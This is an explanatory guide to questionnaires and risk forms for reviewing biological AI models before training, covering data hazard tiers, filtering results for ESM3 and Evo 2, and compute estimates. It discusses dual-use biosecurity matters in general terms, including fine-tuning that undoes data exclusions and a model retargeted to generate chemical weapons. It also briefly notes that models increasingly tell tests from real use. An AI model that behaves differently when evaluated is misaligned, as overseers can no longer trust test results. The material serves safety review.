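# Questionnaires and risk assessment forms for reviewing AI models before training

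## What is a review before training, and why does it start with a form?

A review before training is an assessment of an AI model that does not exist yet. Somebody with a say over the project, such as a funder or a university committee, studies the plan before the main training run and decides whether the work may go ahead, and on what conditions. The reviewer starts from a researcher questionnaire, a fixed set of questions about the planned model: what data it will learn from, how the team will build it, what it is for, and what will prevent misuse or accident. A risk assessment form adds ratings of risk and a record of the decision; CEPI (2026), an international funder of vaccine development, gives one to applicants who propose to build AI tools. (The shorter name "pre-training review" would confuse engineers, who call the first stage of training itself "pre-training".)

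The most detailed published forms come from biology, where AI tools learn from biological data and return predictions, insights or designs. These tools can be dual-use, meaning they are useful for legitimate work but could also be used to cause serious harm. For example, a tool that forecasts how a virus might evade immunity can help vaccine designers prepare, but someone could also misuse its forecasts. Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy*, which binds researchers funded by the British charity, covers AI as well as laboratory work.

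### How a model comes to exist

Modern AI models learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. The order matters to a reviewer because each stage rules out choices that were available before it.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning the data the model will learn from, such as text, images, protein structures or hospital records. They remove duplicates and may also remove material they do not want the model to learn from, which is called data filtering. They choose an architecture, meaning the kind of network, its size, and its inputs and outputs. During training, the network makes a prediction, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats,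 over billions or trillions of examples in the largest projects. These connection strengths, called weights, are numbers stored in a file. They hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The first stage of training a leading general-purpose model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing such a model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a set of radiological images. They alternate between fine-tuning and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they release the model either through a hosted interface, which lets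 them keep control of the weights, or as "open weights" that anyone can download.

The stages overlap in practice, and different organisations may handle different ones, so many applicants start with a model that someone else has trained. A university group may download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on its own data. Fine-tuning can require very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. For a project like that, "before training" has to mean before the group's own training run. Someone else has already chosen the underlying model's data and design, so the reviewer can only ask which model it is and what its makers disclosed about it.

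### Who reviews, and with what power

Funders can attach conditions to the money they award. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* describes how UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, does this, and includes AI in pathogen research among its examples. UKRI can seek further expert opinion, require a formal risk assessment before the work begins, make the award contingent on review by a local safety committee, and reserve a right to check on risk management during the project. It also promises applicants that declaring a misuse risk will not prejudice the funding decision, which is sensible because applicants are less likely to disclose risks if doing so could lose them funding. Funders who sign the *Bio Funders Compact*, a pledge from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), commit to biosecurity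 review before they award money. The compact also suggests clauses that let a funder suspend or terminate a grant after a major violation. These measures do not cover researchers whose money comes from other sources.

A university committee can withhold approval for work by the university's own staff, as biosafety committees have long done for laboratory projects. Under one such committee's form, *IBC Project Registration*, approved projects are reviewed every year, and researchers must register again if they change the methods or the biological agents. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, propose a similar arrangement for biological AI tools, in which the lead researcher flags the project and an institutional board supports the review. They also recognize a weakness in this arrangement, which is that it relies on lead researchers to flag their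 own projects when doing so may delay the work.

The data custodian, the body that holds a dataset, can refuse access to it. It can also limit researchers to a trusted research environment, a closed computing platform where the custodian checks everything before it leaves. Inside a company, the equivalent reviewer is an ethics board, which has only the power that management gives it. Hanke and colleagues warn that private reviews may put commercial interests ahead of a delay.

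A regulator has legal authority. In Britain, for example, nobody may possess certain animal pathogens without a licence from the Health and Safety Executive. But that licence covers physical pathogens, not AI model files. Hanke and colleagues found no legally binding requirement anywhere aimed at misuse of biological AI tools. A US policy on high-risk life sciences research that came out after their paper alludes to AI but doesn't ban its use in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

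### The case for looking early, and the trouble with it

Some precautions only work before training. Data filtering is the clearest example, because a developer cannot leave out data that the model has already learned from. The developers of the biological models ESM3-open, Evo 1 and Evo 2 left some viral sequences out of the training data, and Hanke and colleagues report that the models did worse on misuse-related tasks while keeping their general function. The protection is partial, since someone with the weights can restore some of the missing ability by fine-tuning on the omitted data. But a reviewer who first sees the project when the model is finished would have to ask for a new model to get even this protection.

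Reviewing a project before training also saves staff time and money. At that stage, changing the plan takes some rewriting. After training, the team must modify a model that already has the unwanted ability, monitor its use, or restrict who gets it, all of which take staff and money that an academic group may not have. An early review lets the applicant budget for safety testing. An objection at the publication stage can waste a year of work. Hanke and colleagues argue that strict demands at that stage are unfair to people who have already done the work and face heavy pressure to publish it.

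The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall open weights after release, and that users can strip out safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse, though they acknowledge that most of these models pose no substantial risk. Many developers release such models with open weights and without peer review. For those projects, the plan may be the only thing an outsider can examine while a review can still change anything.

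The main objection to a review before training is that there is no model to test. The reviewer is judging a forecast written by someone who wants the project to go ahead. With general-purpose AI, even an honest forecast may be poor, because new capabilities sometimes emerge that the developers did not predict.

Hanke and colleagues answer that most biological AI tools are narrower than that. Their example is EVEScape, which its developers built specifically to predict viral mutations that escape immune responses. Its purpose was clear before any testing, and a reviewer can reasonably assume that a competent team will succeed. The planned training data offer a second clue, which depends less on the applicant's judgement, since models do worse on tasks that are less like their training data. Laboratory scientists already make similar predictions. A 2024 US policy asked them to say, before an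 experiment, whether they could reasonably anticipate a dangerous outcome.

This is a good answer for a tool with one purpose. It is much weaker for a foundation model, a broad model that others will adapt to many tasks, and Hanke and colleagues concede that dangerous capabilities are harder to foresee in such models. They also concede that experts disagree about what "reasonably anticipated" means, and that slow or inconsistent reviews could push development towards places with less oversight. They call the idea nascent and ask for case studies to validate it. The case for early review therefore rests for now on argument and on the analogy with laboratory oversight. Their paper does not offer better evidence, such as a track record of AI projects that review made safer.

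The review can rely less on a forecast if the developer makes an "if-then" commitment before training. The developer promises that if a later test shows the model has a named capability, it will offer the model only through managed access, which limits use to people who meet stated criteria. The reviewer then has to choose the right test and hold the developer to the promise, but does not have to predict correctly what the model will do.

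### Where the form comes from

Before training, there is no model to inspect, so the reviewer must rely mostly on what the researcher knows, and a form gets the researcher to write it down. Fixed questions also let reviewers compare projects and make it harder for applicants to write only about the benefits. Hanke and colleagues observe that without fixed questions, even responsible developers have had to settle misuse concerns case by case.

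Other fields already require a written review before work begins. The US Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study. The act required research institutions to set up boards to review federally funded experiments on people. A scientist submits a written protocol, and the board can refuse it before any volunteer enrols. A more recent example is the data protection impact assessment. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires an organisation to assess the risks in writing before it uses personal data in a high-risk way. The organisation carries out this assessment itself, much as an applicant does when filling in a questionnaire about a planned model.

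Review forms for biological AI tools follow from earlier British grant forms. In September 2005 two public research councils, the BBSRC and the MRC, and the Wellcome Trust issued a joint policy that added a question about misuse to their application forms. In *Managing risks of research misuse associated with grant funding activities*, Carr (2006) described the funders' consultation with 32 members of their own committees and the influence of a US National Academies report. He said the changes would not be enough on their own to prevent misuse, and pointed to institutional governance, safety rules and careful hiring as the other defences. (UKRI now dates its first statement to 2015, but Carr's slides date the joint policy to 2005.) The 2015 version listed five provisions, again including a question on the application form (BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome Trust, 2015).

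The International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition, in which student teams engineer organisms, went further than the funders had. Some of the materials teams use carry more than ordinary laboratory risk. iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2017) required a team to submit a short "Check-In" before acquiring any organism or part outside an approved list, and the team could begin work with that material only after the safety committee approved by email. iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2018) made complete answers a condition of competing and encouraged students, not their instructors, to write them, though an instructor still had to sign. These rules already contained much of a modern risk assessment form: a trigger, a set of questions, a named person who vouches for the answers, and a committee that can refuse approval.

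When NTI proposed a common mechanism for funders shortly before 2019, it named the iGEM form and the Wellcome statement among models to build on. AI came into the questions later. UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* lists AI and machine learning among the reasons for revising the British policy, and announces a new application question from early 2026. Applicants and reviewers are to consider research tools as well as experiments, and uses the applicant does not intend.

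### What a questionnaire is not

A questionnaire about a planned model is easily confused with the paperwork for a finished one, of which the model card is the best-known example. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each released model, giving its intended uses, the uses it does not suit, and its measured performance across groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type. Developers can't complete a model card before training because there is no performance to measure yet. Even after training, they often omit or only partly complete the sections on evaluation and limitations, according to an analysis of a large number of model cards cited in *MetaGAI* (2026).

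A datasheet does the same job for a dataset, and it comes closer to a review before training. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) recommends that dataset creators read all the questions before they collect any data, so that they notice problems while they can still change course. Its questions also discourage yes-or-no answers, which other questionnaire designers would do well to copy. But a datasheet informs whoever uses the data next, and no one has to approve it.

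A capability evaluation is a test of what a trained or partly trained model can do. Its results are observations, so they are stronger evidence than the expectations recorded in a questionnaire, but they are not conclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. The report also notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

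A safety case is more ambitious than any of these. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes its definition from safety-critical engineering: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Carmakers, healthcare providers and the high-rise building industry have adopted the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires the argument to be about outcomes, so a list of tests performed or standards followed is not enough. An applicant who writes "we will filter the training data" has described a process that hasn't happened yet. A safety case would need evidence that the filtering took place and that it left the finished model safe enough for its stated use.

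## What does the reviewer need to know about the training data?

When the applicant fills in the form, the model is only a plan, but most of the training data already exist. The datasets have names, version numbers, owners and licences, so a reviewer can get more definite answers about data than about most other topics on the form. Those answers also deserve close attention. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a US National Academies report, describes biological data as the leading indicator of emerging AI capabilities. It adds that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. An applicant with a rare dataset may therefore be able to build something that other teams can't.

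### Where the data come from, and whether the team may use them

The form should ask for the source and version of every dataset, because public databases change. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, gives a good example of the detail needed. It describes a model that learned from the DNA of organisms across the tree of life. The team took microbial genomes from releases 214.1 and 220.0 of a named database. They downloaded the genomes of animals, plants and other complex organisms on 31 May 2024, and they report how many remained after each cleaning step (16,704, then 15,148, then 15,032). Anyone can download those files and inspect them. If an applicant writes only "public genome data", the reviewer can't judge any of the later answers about hazard or filtering, and should send the form back.

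The licence determines whether the team may train on the data and what it may do with the resulting model. Data that anyone can download may still carry conditions. For example, the developers of the protein model ESM3 took some of its training data from a large DNA archive. They used "all non-restricted studies", which implies that the archive also holds restricted ones. Models have licences too. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* allows people to share and adapt the open version of ESM3, and its outputs, for non-commercial purposes. A company that plans to fine-tune that model, or to generate training data with it, would need to make sure the licence permits this before it starts.

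When training data comes from people or communities, the reviewer needs to know what they consented to. *Connecting biospecimens and data*, a review of biobanks and genomic research in low- and middle-income countries, treats the Nagoya Protocol as the minimum standard. The protocol is an international agreement that calls for prior informed consent, mutually agreed terms and benefit sharing. The review also recommends the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which give communities a continuing say over their data. The form should ask what the donors agreed to and whether that covers training an AI model. People who gave blood for a study of one disease may not have agreed to its use in a general model that other groups will adapt. The reviewer can then approve the dataset, ask the team to seek new consent, or exclude the dataset.

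The applicant should also state whether the team already has access to the data or has only applied for it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses committees to screen requests for human genetic data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that these committees can take months and that applicants can rarely appeal. A funder that awards money before access is certain may pay for a team that has no data to train on.

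Personal data need a separate question because a model can sometimes reproduce its training data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tests this on Evo 2. The attacker enters a short stretch of DNA, sees only how the model continues it, and checks whether the continuation copies a training sequence. The study covers 304 runs on DNA from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry, and also tests messenger RNA. The viral DNA is not personal data, but if a model had been trained on patients' genomes, the same attack could expose a patient's genetic information.

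The reviewer needs to know how many records come from people, whether anyone could identify those people, and where the training will take place. Bloomfield and colleagues want trusted research environments to guard against extraction when a model trains inside them. They name OpenSAFELY in England among the working examples in health research, but acknowledge that none of these involves large AI training runs. An applicant who proposes to train in a trusted research environment should confirm that it has enough computing power.

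### Which data are hazardous

A yes-or-no question about hazardous data is of little use to a reviewer, because applicants will define "hazardous" differently. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a common scale of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by what an AI system could learn from them. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so BDL-3 data need not come from a level-3 laboratory.

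| Tier | What puts data in the tier | Access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything outside the higher tiers, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits |
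| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the range of hosts | Accredited identity | The same, plus hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses from families likely to infect people, such as how readily they spread | Approval of the intended use | Trusted research environment, with closer monitoring of users |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make viruses from families with human pandemic potential more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance | Trusted research environment, with the strictest identity checks and a record of where data came from |

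BDL-1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses. The higher tiers mostly cover functional data, which are measurements or labels that show how a virus behaves. The tier determines which controls the team must have in place before it holds the data. An applicant whose data all fall in BDL-0 can skip the rest of the hazard questions.

Some of the proposed controls don't work well yet. Hidden marks in a dataset are hard to preserve when people edit the data, and Bloomfield and colleagues think it may be impossible to hide sensitive data durably from the people who process it. If an applicant lists one of these measures, the reviewer should ask to see it working.

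Bloomfield and colleagues call the tiers a vocabulary and a set of hypotheses that still need testing. They assume that a model gains abilities close to the information in its data, and that functional data matter most because living systems are too complex and noisy for anyone to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. They admit that several models already predict viral fitness, roughly how well a virus functions, from sequences without any functional data. If broad models prove generally good at this, the strictest controls would protect the wrong data, and they say they would have to revise the scheme. They ask for experiments that add or remove one kind of data and measure the change in the model.

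The tiers also need clearer wording. Each of the four upper tiers covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things, although Bloomfield and colleagues criticise that phrase in US laboratory rules as too vague. They propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write objective rules naming virus families, data types and quantities. Until those rules exist, two honest applicants could put the same dataset in different tiers, so the form should ask applicants to explain their choice.

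The scheme has less formal backing than some coverage suggests. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for governing such data. According to the abstract of Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, the researchers endorsed a general appeal after a conference. Their endorsement shows support for controlling some data, but not for these five tiers specifically.

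### What happened when developers left data out

In a supplement to their main paper, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe how they filtered the training data for ESM3-open, the public version of ESM3. They listed about 4 million viral protein sequences and, separately, sequences from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They then used a search program to remove the 10.6 million training sequences that closely resembled a listed one. They also deleted 14% of the keywords that users could give the model as prompts, because those keywords related to viruses or toxins.

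To measure the filter's effect, the team trained a second model with the same amount of computing but no filtering. Both models predicted how single mutations would affect a protein, and the team compared the predictions with laboratory measurements in 217 datasets, 28 of them viral. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means that the model put the mutations in the same order as the laboratory did and 0 means no relationship. On viral proteins, the average score was 0.28 without the filter and 0.17 with it. A simple table of which amino acids tend to replace each other does about as well as the filtered model did on these proteins. On other proteins, the average score was 0.46 without the filter and 0.45 with it.

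The result depended on the task, though. When the models predicted the three-dimensional structure of viral proteins, the score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A reviewer who reads that filtering "reduced viral performance" should ask which ability the team measured.

Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from Evo 2's training data. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. The model was poor at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses, and its scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements of proteins from viruses that infect people. When the team tried to make the model generate such proteins, the results were effectively random.

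These results are striking, but nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that we therefore don't know how well the model would have done with the missing data. Even the unfiltered ESM3 model scored only 0.28 on viral mutations, so part of Evo 2's weakness might have existed without the filtering.

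Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. At every size, removing them made the models worse at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. For predicting the effects of mutations, the drop was statistically clear only in the two largest models, where the correlation fell by 0.068 and 0.124.

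Filtering viral sequences out of the training data affected large models more than small ones. From the smallest to the largest model, the score on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost the same. The same exclusion may therefore do little in a small university model and much more in a large one, at least until someone fine-tunes the model on the missing sequences.

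The average also hides large differences between virus families. Among families with enough test sequences to count, one accounted for about 77.5% of the largest filtered model's lost ability to fill in viral proteins. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation prediction had got worse. Two other families showed almost no change. A developer could therefore truthfully report a lower average score on viruses even if the model is about as capable as before on the virus that worries the reviewer. The form should ask for results by category wherever the applicant cites earlier tests of a filter.

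### Why "harmful data excluded" is too coarse an answer

Maiwald and colleagues define six sets of proteins that a developer might remove, each contained in the one before. The widest includes all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms. The next is viral proteins alone, followed by those from viruses that infect eukaryotes, viruses that infect people, and viral pathogens of concern. The narrowest covers one type of influenza virus. An applicant who removed any of the six could say they had excluded harmful data. Evo 2 and ESM3-open also follow different exclusion rules, and ESM3-open's covers viruses of every kind and some toxins.

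Even with a clear rule, the filter will miss some records. Suppose 1,000,000 records should be removed. A filter that catches 90% of them leaves 100,000 in the training data, and one that catches 99.9% leaves 1,000. Two applicants using these filters could both write "we filtered the data", but one would train on a hundred times as much unwanted material as the other. The number left is the number that should be removed multiplied by the miss rate, the share of those records that the filter fails to catch. A reviewer needs both figures, because even a low miss rate can leave many unwanted records in a huge collection.

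Which records the filter misses also matters. Hayes and colleagues based their filter on earlier findings that a protein model's performance depends closely on how many similar sequences it was trained on. If that holds, 1,000 missed records from one virus family would probably teach a model more about that family than 1,000 scattered across hundreds of families. Filters can also remove harmless records. One that wrongly flags 1% of 100 million harmless records discards a million of them, which may hurt the project without improving safety.

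A miss rate is reliable only if the labels behind it are accurate. Hayes and colleagues write that their procedure removes viral proteins with "both high sensitivity and specificity", judged by the labels in UniProt, a public protein database. Sensitivity is the share of unwanted records that the filter catches, and specificity is the share of harmless records that it leaves alone. If the filter fails to catch a viral protein that UniProt doesn't label as viral, the test won't count it as a miss. The reviewer should ask for both the miss rate and the labels used to calculate it.

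So the form should ask for four things in place of the general assurance:

- The exclusion rule, in enough detail for another team to apply it.
- The tool, with its version and settings.
- The measured miss rate, tested on records that the team didn't use to build the filter.
- The name of whoever checked the result.

The answer can be short, as in this invented example: "We will remove every protein that UniProt labels as viral, and anything our search program matches to one at the threshold given below. In a test on 20,000 labelled viral proteins, the filter missed 60. The university's bioinformatics unit ran the test." At that miss rate of 0.3%, about 3,000 of every million records that should be removed would remain in the training data. The reviewer can decide whether that is acceptable for this project.

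Some applicants won't have built the filter when they fill in the form. They can commit to a maximum miss rate, and the reviewer can approve the project on condition that they report the measured rate before the main training run.

### Data that do not exist yet

Synthetic data, which are generated by a computer model, can make up a large part of a biological dataset. EvolutionaryScale started with 2.78 billion natural proteins and used synthetic data to bring the total to 3.15 billion sequences. The share is far higher for protein structures. The ESM3 supplement lists 236 million of them, of which only about 200,000 came from the main public archive of experimentally determined structures. Nearly all the rest came from databases of computer predictions.

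If a team removes viral sequences from its natural data and then adds synthetic data from a model trained on viral data, some of the excluded information may come back. The form should require the team to state which model generated the synthetic data, what that model was trained on, and whether the team will run its filter again after adding the data. The reviewer can then decide whether to require filtering after the addition as well as before. Bloomfield and colleagues include both predicted and measured structures of viral proteins in BDL-1, so data aren't exempt from the scheme just because they are synthetic.

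Some projects will also produce new laboratory data. Typically, the model suggests designs, the laboratory tests them, and the team trains the model further on the results. Brixi and colleagues expect that improving Evo 2's outputs may require this kind of experimental feedback. A reviewer who looks only at the starting dataset would miss the new data, which may be more sensitive. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, identify a shortage of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models. They also note that automated laboratories, including ones researchers can hire remotely, increasingly help to generate data.

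The form should ask what the team will measure, roughly how much data it will produce, and whether the results will go back into the model. Bloomfield and colleagues want the lead researcher to assign a tier before collecting any data, and a committee to check that decision by a guaranteed deadline. A team that classifies its results afterwards may already have shared them. The reviewer must also decide when the approval ends, which might be after a fixed number of rounds or when the team starts to measure a trait in a higher tier.

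### The cost to open science

Many biologists share data freely, with good reason. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* credits large shared datasets with faster work on medical countermeasures for pandemics, among other benefits. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, told the US standards agency NIST that it expected no consensus in the field on the best way to reduce the risks of biological AI. It listed data restrictions among the options. Controlled access has also drawn complaints from scientists, who said that some NIH committee decisions on genetic data looked arbitrary or seemed meant to block disfavoured research.

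Bloomfield and colleagues accept much of this. They want most biological data to stay open, and *Bioinfohazards*, from the podcast Cognitive Revolution, estimates the restricted share at 1%. Their rules would apply only to newly created data and would include guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body. They also argue that controls could help open science, because developers have less reason to keep a model closed if the data needed to give it dangerous abilities are hard to get.

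Limiting the rules to new data makes them much easier for scientists to accept, but it leaves everything already on the internet unrestricted by them. For now, most projects a reviewer sees will use existing public data, and the tiers can help classify that data but can't restrict access to it.

The hardest case is a new epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), whose University of Virginia author admires the proposal, asks how it would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". That should help once everyone agrees that there is one. In the first weeks, however, someone has to decide whether there is, and scientists would also want earlier data on related viruses, which the exemption doesn't clearly cover. The proposal would be stronger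 if it specified who decides and how quickly.

A vaccine team that wants to predict how a virus will change may need the very data that a filter would remove, so requiring the team to exclude them would amount to refusing the project. In that case, it makes more sense for the reviewer to allow the data and ask who will have access to them, where the training will happen, and what the team will do with the data afterwards.

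## What do architecture, compute and purpose tell the reviewer?

Two teams can train models on the same protein sequences and build very different tools, such as one that sorts proteins into families and one that generates new proteins with requested properties. The reviewer needs to know the model's architecture, how much compute will be used to train it, and what people will use it for to tell the two projects apart.

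### What to ask about the design

The sample answers below come from an invented project that looks for heat-resistant enzymes to recycle plastic.

| Ask about | Why | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Points to comparable models and suitable tests | A transformer, the same design as the protein model ESM-2 |
| Inputs and outputs | Show what a user can ask for and get back | Takes a protein sequence, returns a predicted melting temperature |
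| Size | Gives the compute, once the amount of data is known | 650 million weights |
| Training objective | Shows what the training rewards | A small gap between predicted and measured temperatures |
| Starting model | May bring abilities that the team's own data don't explain | ESM-2, with the exact version and source |
| Connected tools and equipment | Can turn a prediction into an action | None |
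| Autonomy | Shows where a person can stop the work | A scientist decides which enzymes to test |
| Intended use | Gives the reviewer something to compare later changes with | Choosing enzymes for one recycling process |

A reviewer learns less from the type of network than applicants may expect. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) points out that GPT-4 and AlphaFold2 both use the transformer, a design that relates each part of an input to the other parts. Yet GPT-4 writes text, while AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Knowing the type of network is more useful for planning tests. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* explains that a tester can give a chatbot a bank of written questions, but needs computational tasks for a model that doesn't use ordinary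 language.

The training objective should be stated precisely because a small change to it can reverse a tool's purpose. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (Zhang, Chakraborty et al., 2025) describes how researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery model, which then generated known chemical weapons within hours. The experiment took place on a computer, and making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. But a reviewer who had read only the stated purpose, finding medicines, would not have foreseen the problem. The form should therefore include a question about whether users will be able to set their own goals for the model.

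### Predicting a property and generating a design

A predictive model gives information about an item the user already has, while a generative model proposes a new one. CHIEF, a predictive model, learned from more than 60,000 images of tissue slides and can identify cancerous regions. A reviewer of a project like that would worry mainly about patients' privacy and wrong diagnoses. ProGen, a generative model, writes new protein sequences, and Zhang and colleagues report that some of them worked in laboratory experiments.

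Generative models usually need closer attention. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, focuses on tools that contribute to design, engineering, optimisation or the planning of experiments. It sets aside many analytic tools, such as those for harmless classification or quality control. This is a sensible way to divide a reviewer's time, but a predictive model can also serve as a simple design tool, because a user who can score one candidate with it can score thousands and keep the best.

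What a model predicts therefore matters as much as whether it generates anything. EVEScape, which forecasts how viruses escape immunity, is a predictor, yet *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) cites the EVEScape work for the only one of its worrying examples that scientists had fully realised and validated by publication. By contrast, a model that generates recycling enzymes may raise no security concern.

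Generated designs also have to work outside the computer, and someone must make and test them to find out whether they do. This is still a real obstacle, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that they fail. Zhang and colleagues describe a project in which genome models designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable.

### Connected tools and autonomy

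An AI agent is a model that can plan a multi-step task and use other software to carry it out. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that the risk from a biological design tool changes fundamentally when someone connects it to a general-purpose AI system or builds it into an agent that automates repeated attempts. Many biological tools are hard to use because a newcomer has to install the software, prepare the inputs and judge whether the outputs make sense. An agent can do some of this work. If it can also send instructions to an automated laboratory, it removes some of the practical work too.

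The argument is plausible, but *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* noted in 2025 that none of the small studies done by then had assessed how combining language models, biological models and robots changes the risk. The reviewer can still ask for facts about the project, such as which programs the model can call, whether it can order materials or start a machine, and whether results go back into the model without anyone checking them.

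Applicants often describe such systems as having a "human in the loop". This could mean that a scientist runs every query and chooses every experiment, or that the system chooses and runs the experiments overnight and a scientist reads the summary in the morning. The form should ask at which steps the work must wait for a person's approval, and what that person will see when deciding.

### How to estimate the compute

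Training compute is one of the few answers that a reviewer can check with arithmetic. For a dense transformer, meaning one that uses all its weights on every piece of data, the usual estimate is:

**compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The parameters here are the weights. A token is the unit in which the model reads its data, such as a word fragment in a language model or a single letter of DNA in Evo 2. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

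The times below assume a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic speed for a recent data-centre chip.

| Project | Calculation | Compute in FLOP | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model with 3 billion parameters | 6 × 3 billion × 1 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²² | 1.4 years |
| The largest version of Evo 2 | 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 177 years |
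| Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters | 6 × 7 billion × 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 hours |

Teams shorten these times by using many chips at once. A university group with 64 chips could train the 3-billion-parameter model in about eight days. A run the size of Evo 2's needs a very large cluster. The Evo 2 figures come from the parameter and token counts published by Brixi and colleagues.

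The fine-tuning figure can easily mislead a reviewer, because a run of 29 hours on one chip builds on a model that has already had far more training. Suppose that model is the smaller version of Evo 2, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its original training took about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, 2,400 times as much as the fine-tuning. A form that covered only the applicant's own run would record about 0.04% of the computing behind the finished model.

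A small training run can also weaken a precaution that someone else took. Pannu and colleagues describe a genome model whose developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Within a few weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned the open model on those viruses. Pannu and colleagues conclude that the exclusion did little to reduce risk in practice. That seems a little strong, since the fine-tuning shows how easily others can try to undo the exclusion, but not how capable the model became.

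The form should therefore ask for the compute of the planned run and, separately, the name and training compute of the starting model. If the model's makers never published that figure, the applicant should write "unknown" rather than leave the box empty.

The formula has several limits:

- Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Counting all of them makes the estimate too high, so the applicant should count only the ones in use.
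- A transformer compares the parts of its input with each other, and the formula leaves out most of this work. The omission matters more as inputs get longer, as they do with DNA.
- AlphaFold applies the same weights to every pair of positions in a protein, so a count of tokens misses most of the computing. Evo 2 isn't a pure transformer either, which makes its figure approximate.
- Repetition counts. A team that goes through 1 billion tokens five times trains on 5 billion.
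- Fine-tuning methods that leave most weights unchanged need fewer than six operations per parameter.

The reviewer can use the budget as a second check, because compute also equals the number of chips multiplied by their running time and sustained speed. At the speed assumed above, the 3-billion-parameter model needs 12,500 chip-hours. If the applicant has budgeted for 500, those will provide only about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Either the model is smaller than the form says or someone else is funding the remaining chip-hours, and the reviewer should find out which.

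### The 10²³ threshold

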